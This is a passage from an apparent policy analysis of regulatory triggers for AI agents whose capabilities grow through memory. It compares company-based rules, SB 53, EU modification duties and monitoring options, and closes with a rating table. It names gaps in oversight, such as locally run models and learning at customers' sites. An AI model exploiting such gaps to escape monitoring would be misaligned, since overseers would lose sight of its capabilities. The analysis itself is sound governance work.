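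Monitoring each request intrudes on privacy far more than monitoring a training run, because the requests contain users' words. *Beyond Training* notes that the law in this area is less developed than the technology. Providers also delete much of this text. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to keep nothing. An agent may learn for a year, much longer than those logs last, so an investigator would need the customer's records to find out how it had changed.

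Ansari's ratings cover models that commercial providers run for their customers. If the insurer runs a downloaded model on its own computers, no provider counts the tokens or enforces a rate limit. The insurer could install similar controls itself, but a regulator would then have to inspect the insurer.

### Regulating the company

Another approach is to place continuous duties on certain companies instead of trying to detect when an agent becomes more capable. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, June 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for applying rules to the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, rather than to individual models or uses. One possible trigger is a company's annual spending on AI research and development, and they give $1 billion as an illustrative threshold.

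Ball and Ramakrishnan, like Ord and Hooker, think training compute has become a weaker guide to capability. Many of the risks also come from a company's overall conduct, such as how well it protects its models from theft and how it uses them internally. Regulating the company would resemble bank supervision, in which the supervisor examines the whole bank and doesn't wait for one loan to exceed a limit. Small companies and most users of AI would be exempt, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider an advantage.

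Growth in an agent's memory doesn't affect whether a company-based trigger applies. But if a large developer must continuously assess the risks of its agents, those assessments can include memory, however little compute it took to write the notes. Spending is also fairly easy to check without access to notes or customers' requests, because auditors already examine company accounts. Lawmakers would still have to define which spending counts as AI research.

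California's SB 53 uses a company's size in a more limited way. It places extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework, on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. But the revenue test applies only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model above the law's compute threshold. A new company that has trained such a model but sells little is still a frontier developer, with fewer duties. A bank with $50 billion in revenue and thousands of learning agents is outside the law if it has never trained such a model. The revenue test therefore doesn't close the gap that memory creates, because it only adjusts the duties of companies the compute threshold already covers.

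A revenue test may identify a company late, because a company can spend billions on AI for years before it earns much. A test based on research spending is closer to what concerns Ball and Ramakrishnan, but it would miss a small group that combines a free model with a borrowed skill library.

The main objection for memory is that the learning may happen outside the company that developed the model. If a developer trains a model and sells it to an insurer, the insurer's agent can then learn on the insurer's premises from documents the developer never sees. Duties on the developer might not cover that improvement at all.

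One reply is that the most important learning may happen inside the developer. A frontier company's own agents can spend months building skills in AI research or hacking, using its strongest models and much of its computing power. A company-based rule covers this case better than one that applies when a model goes on sale.

Another reply is that developers can prepare for what happens at a customer's site even if they can't watch it. They design many of the memory tools, choose the default settings, and can test what their models do after a thousand practice tasks. A regulator could require them to run such tests and to warn customers about the kinds of notes that cause trouble. If the developer also hosts the memory, as Anthropic does with its managed agents, it could report totals, such as how often agents change their notes, without anyone reading the contents. These totals wouldn't reveal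 what a particular agent had learned.

EU law can also make the customer responsible, because a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then share information and give reasonable technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. But Schnurr finds no direct duty on the customer to tell the original provider about a modification. Even a provider with few customers may know little about how they use its system. An insurer might not realise that its agent's notes amount to a modification, and nobody else would be able to tell it.

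Opinions differ on how quickly to regulate these customers directly. *Beyond Training* cites Williams and colleagues, who studied companies that adapt other companies' models. They favour starting with duties on the original developers and voluntary guidance, then adding direct regulation later if necessary. That would spare many small businesses, but for a time only voluntary measures would cover much of the learning at customers' sites.

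A trigger based on a customer's size could cover large customers. Insurers, banks and hospitals already have supervisors who inspect their records, and these supervisors could ask how an institution's agents have changed since the last visit. This trigger would miss a small company or a criminal group that runs a downloaded model, and the other triggers wouldn't reliably cover them either.

### Comparing the triggers

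The triggers can complement one another. A rule based on company size could determine which companies have continuing duties, and a pre-approved plan could specify when an agent needs another test. The table rates how well each trigger signals capability gained from memory, and includes a test of the agent with its memory for comparison.

| Trigger | Moves when memory adds capability? | Stays still otherwise? | Can an outsider verify it? | Cost in money | Cost in privacy |
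|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of the agent with its memory | Yes, on the tasks tested | Mostly, with a reset control | Yes, with access to the agent and a copy of its memory | High | Moderate |
| Substantial modification | Only if compliance or purpose changes | Fairly well | Partly, since most providers assess themselves | High once it applies | Moderate |
| Limits in a pre-approved plan | Yes, if the plan limits capability | Fairly well | Yes, if a regulator reviews the plan and the results | Moderate | Low to moderate |
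| Any change in the memory log | Yes | No, trivial edits count too | Only with access to the logs | Low to moderate | High |
| Number or size of notes | Unreliably | No | Only with access to the store | Very low | Low |
| Number of users | No | No, it follows sales | Fairly easily | Low | Low |
| Autonomy | Sometimes | Partly | Permissions easily, behaviour only from logs | Moderate | Moderate to high |
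| Tool access | Rarely, unless a skill acts as a new tool | Mostly | Yes, from the list of tools | Low | Low |
| Run-time compute | Unreliably, and it may fall | No, it follows use | Yes, from billing records | Low | Low for totals, high for single requests |
| Company revenue or research spending | No, but duties apply throughout | No, it follows business growth | Yes, from audited accounts | Low to check, higher to comply with | Low |
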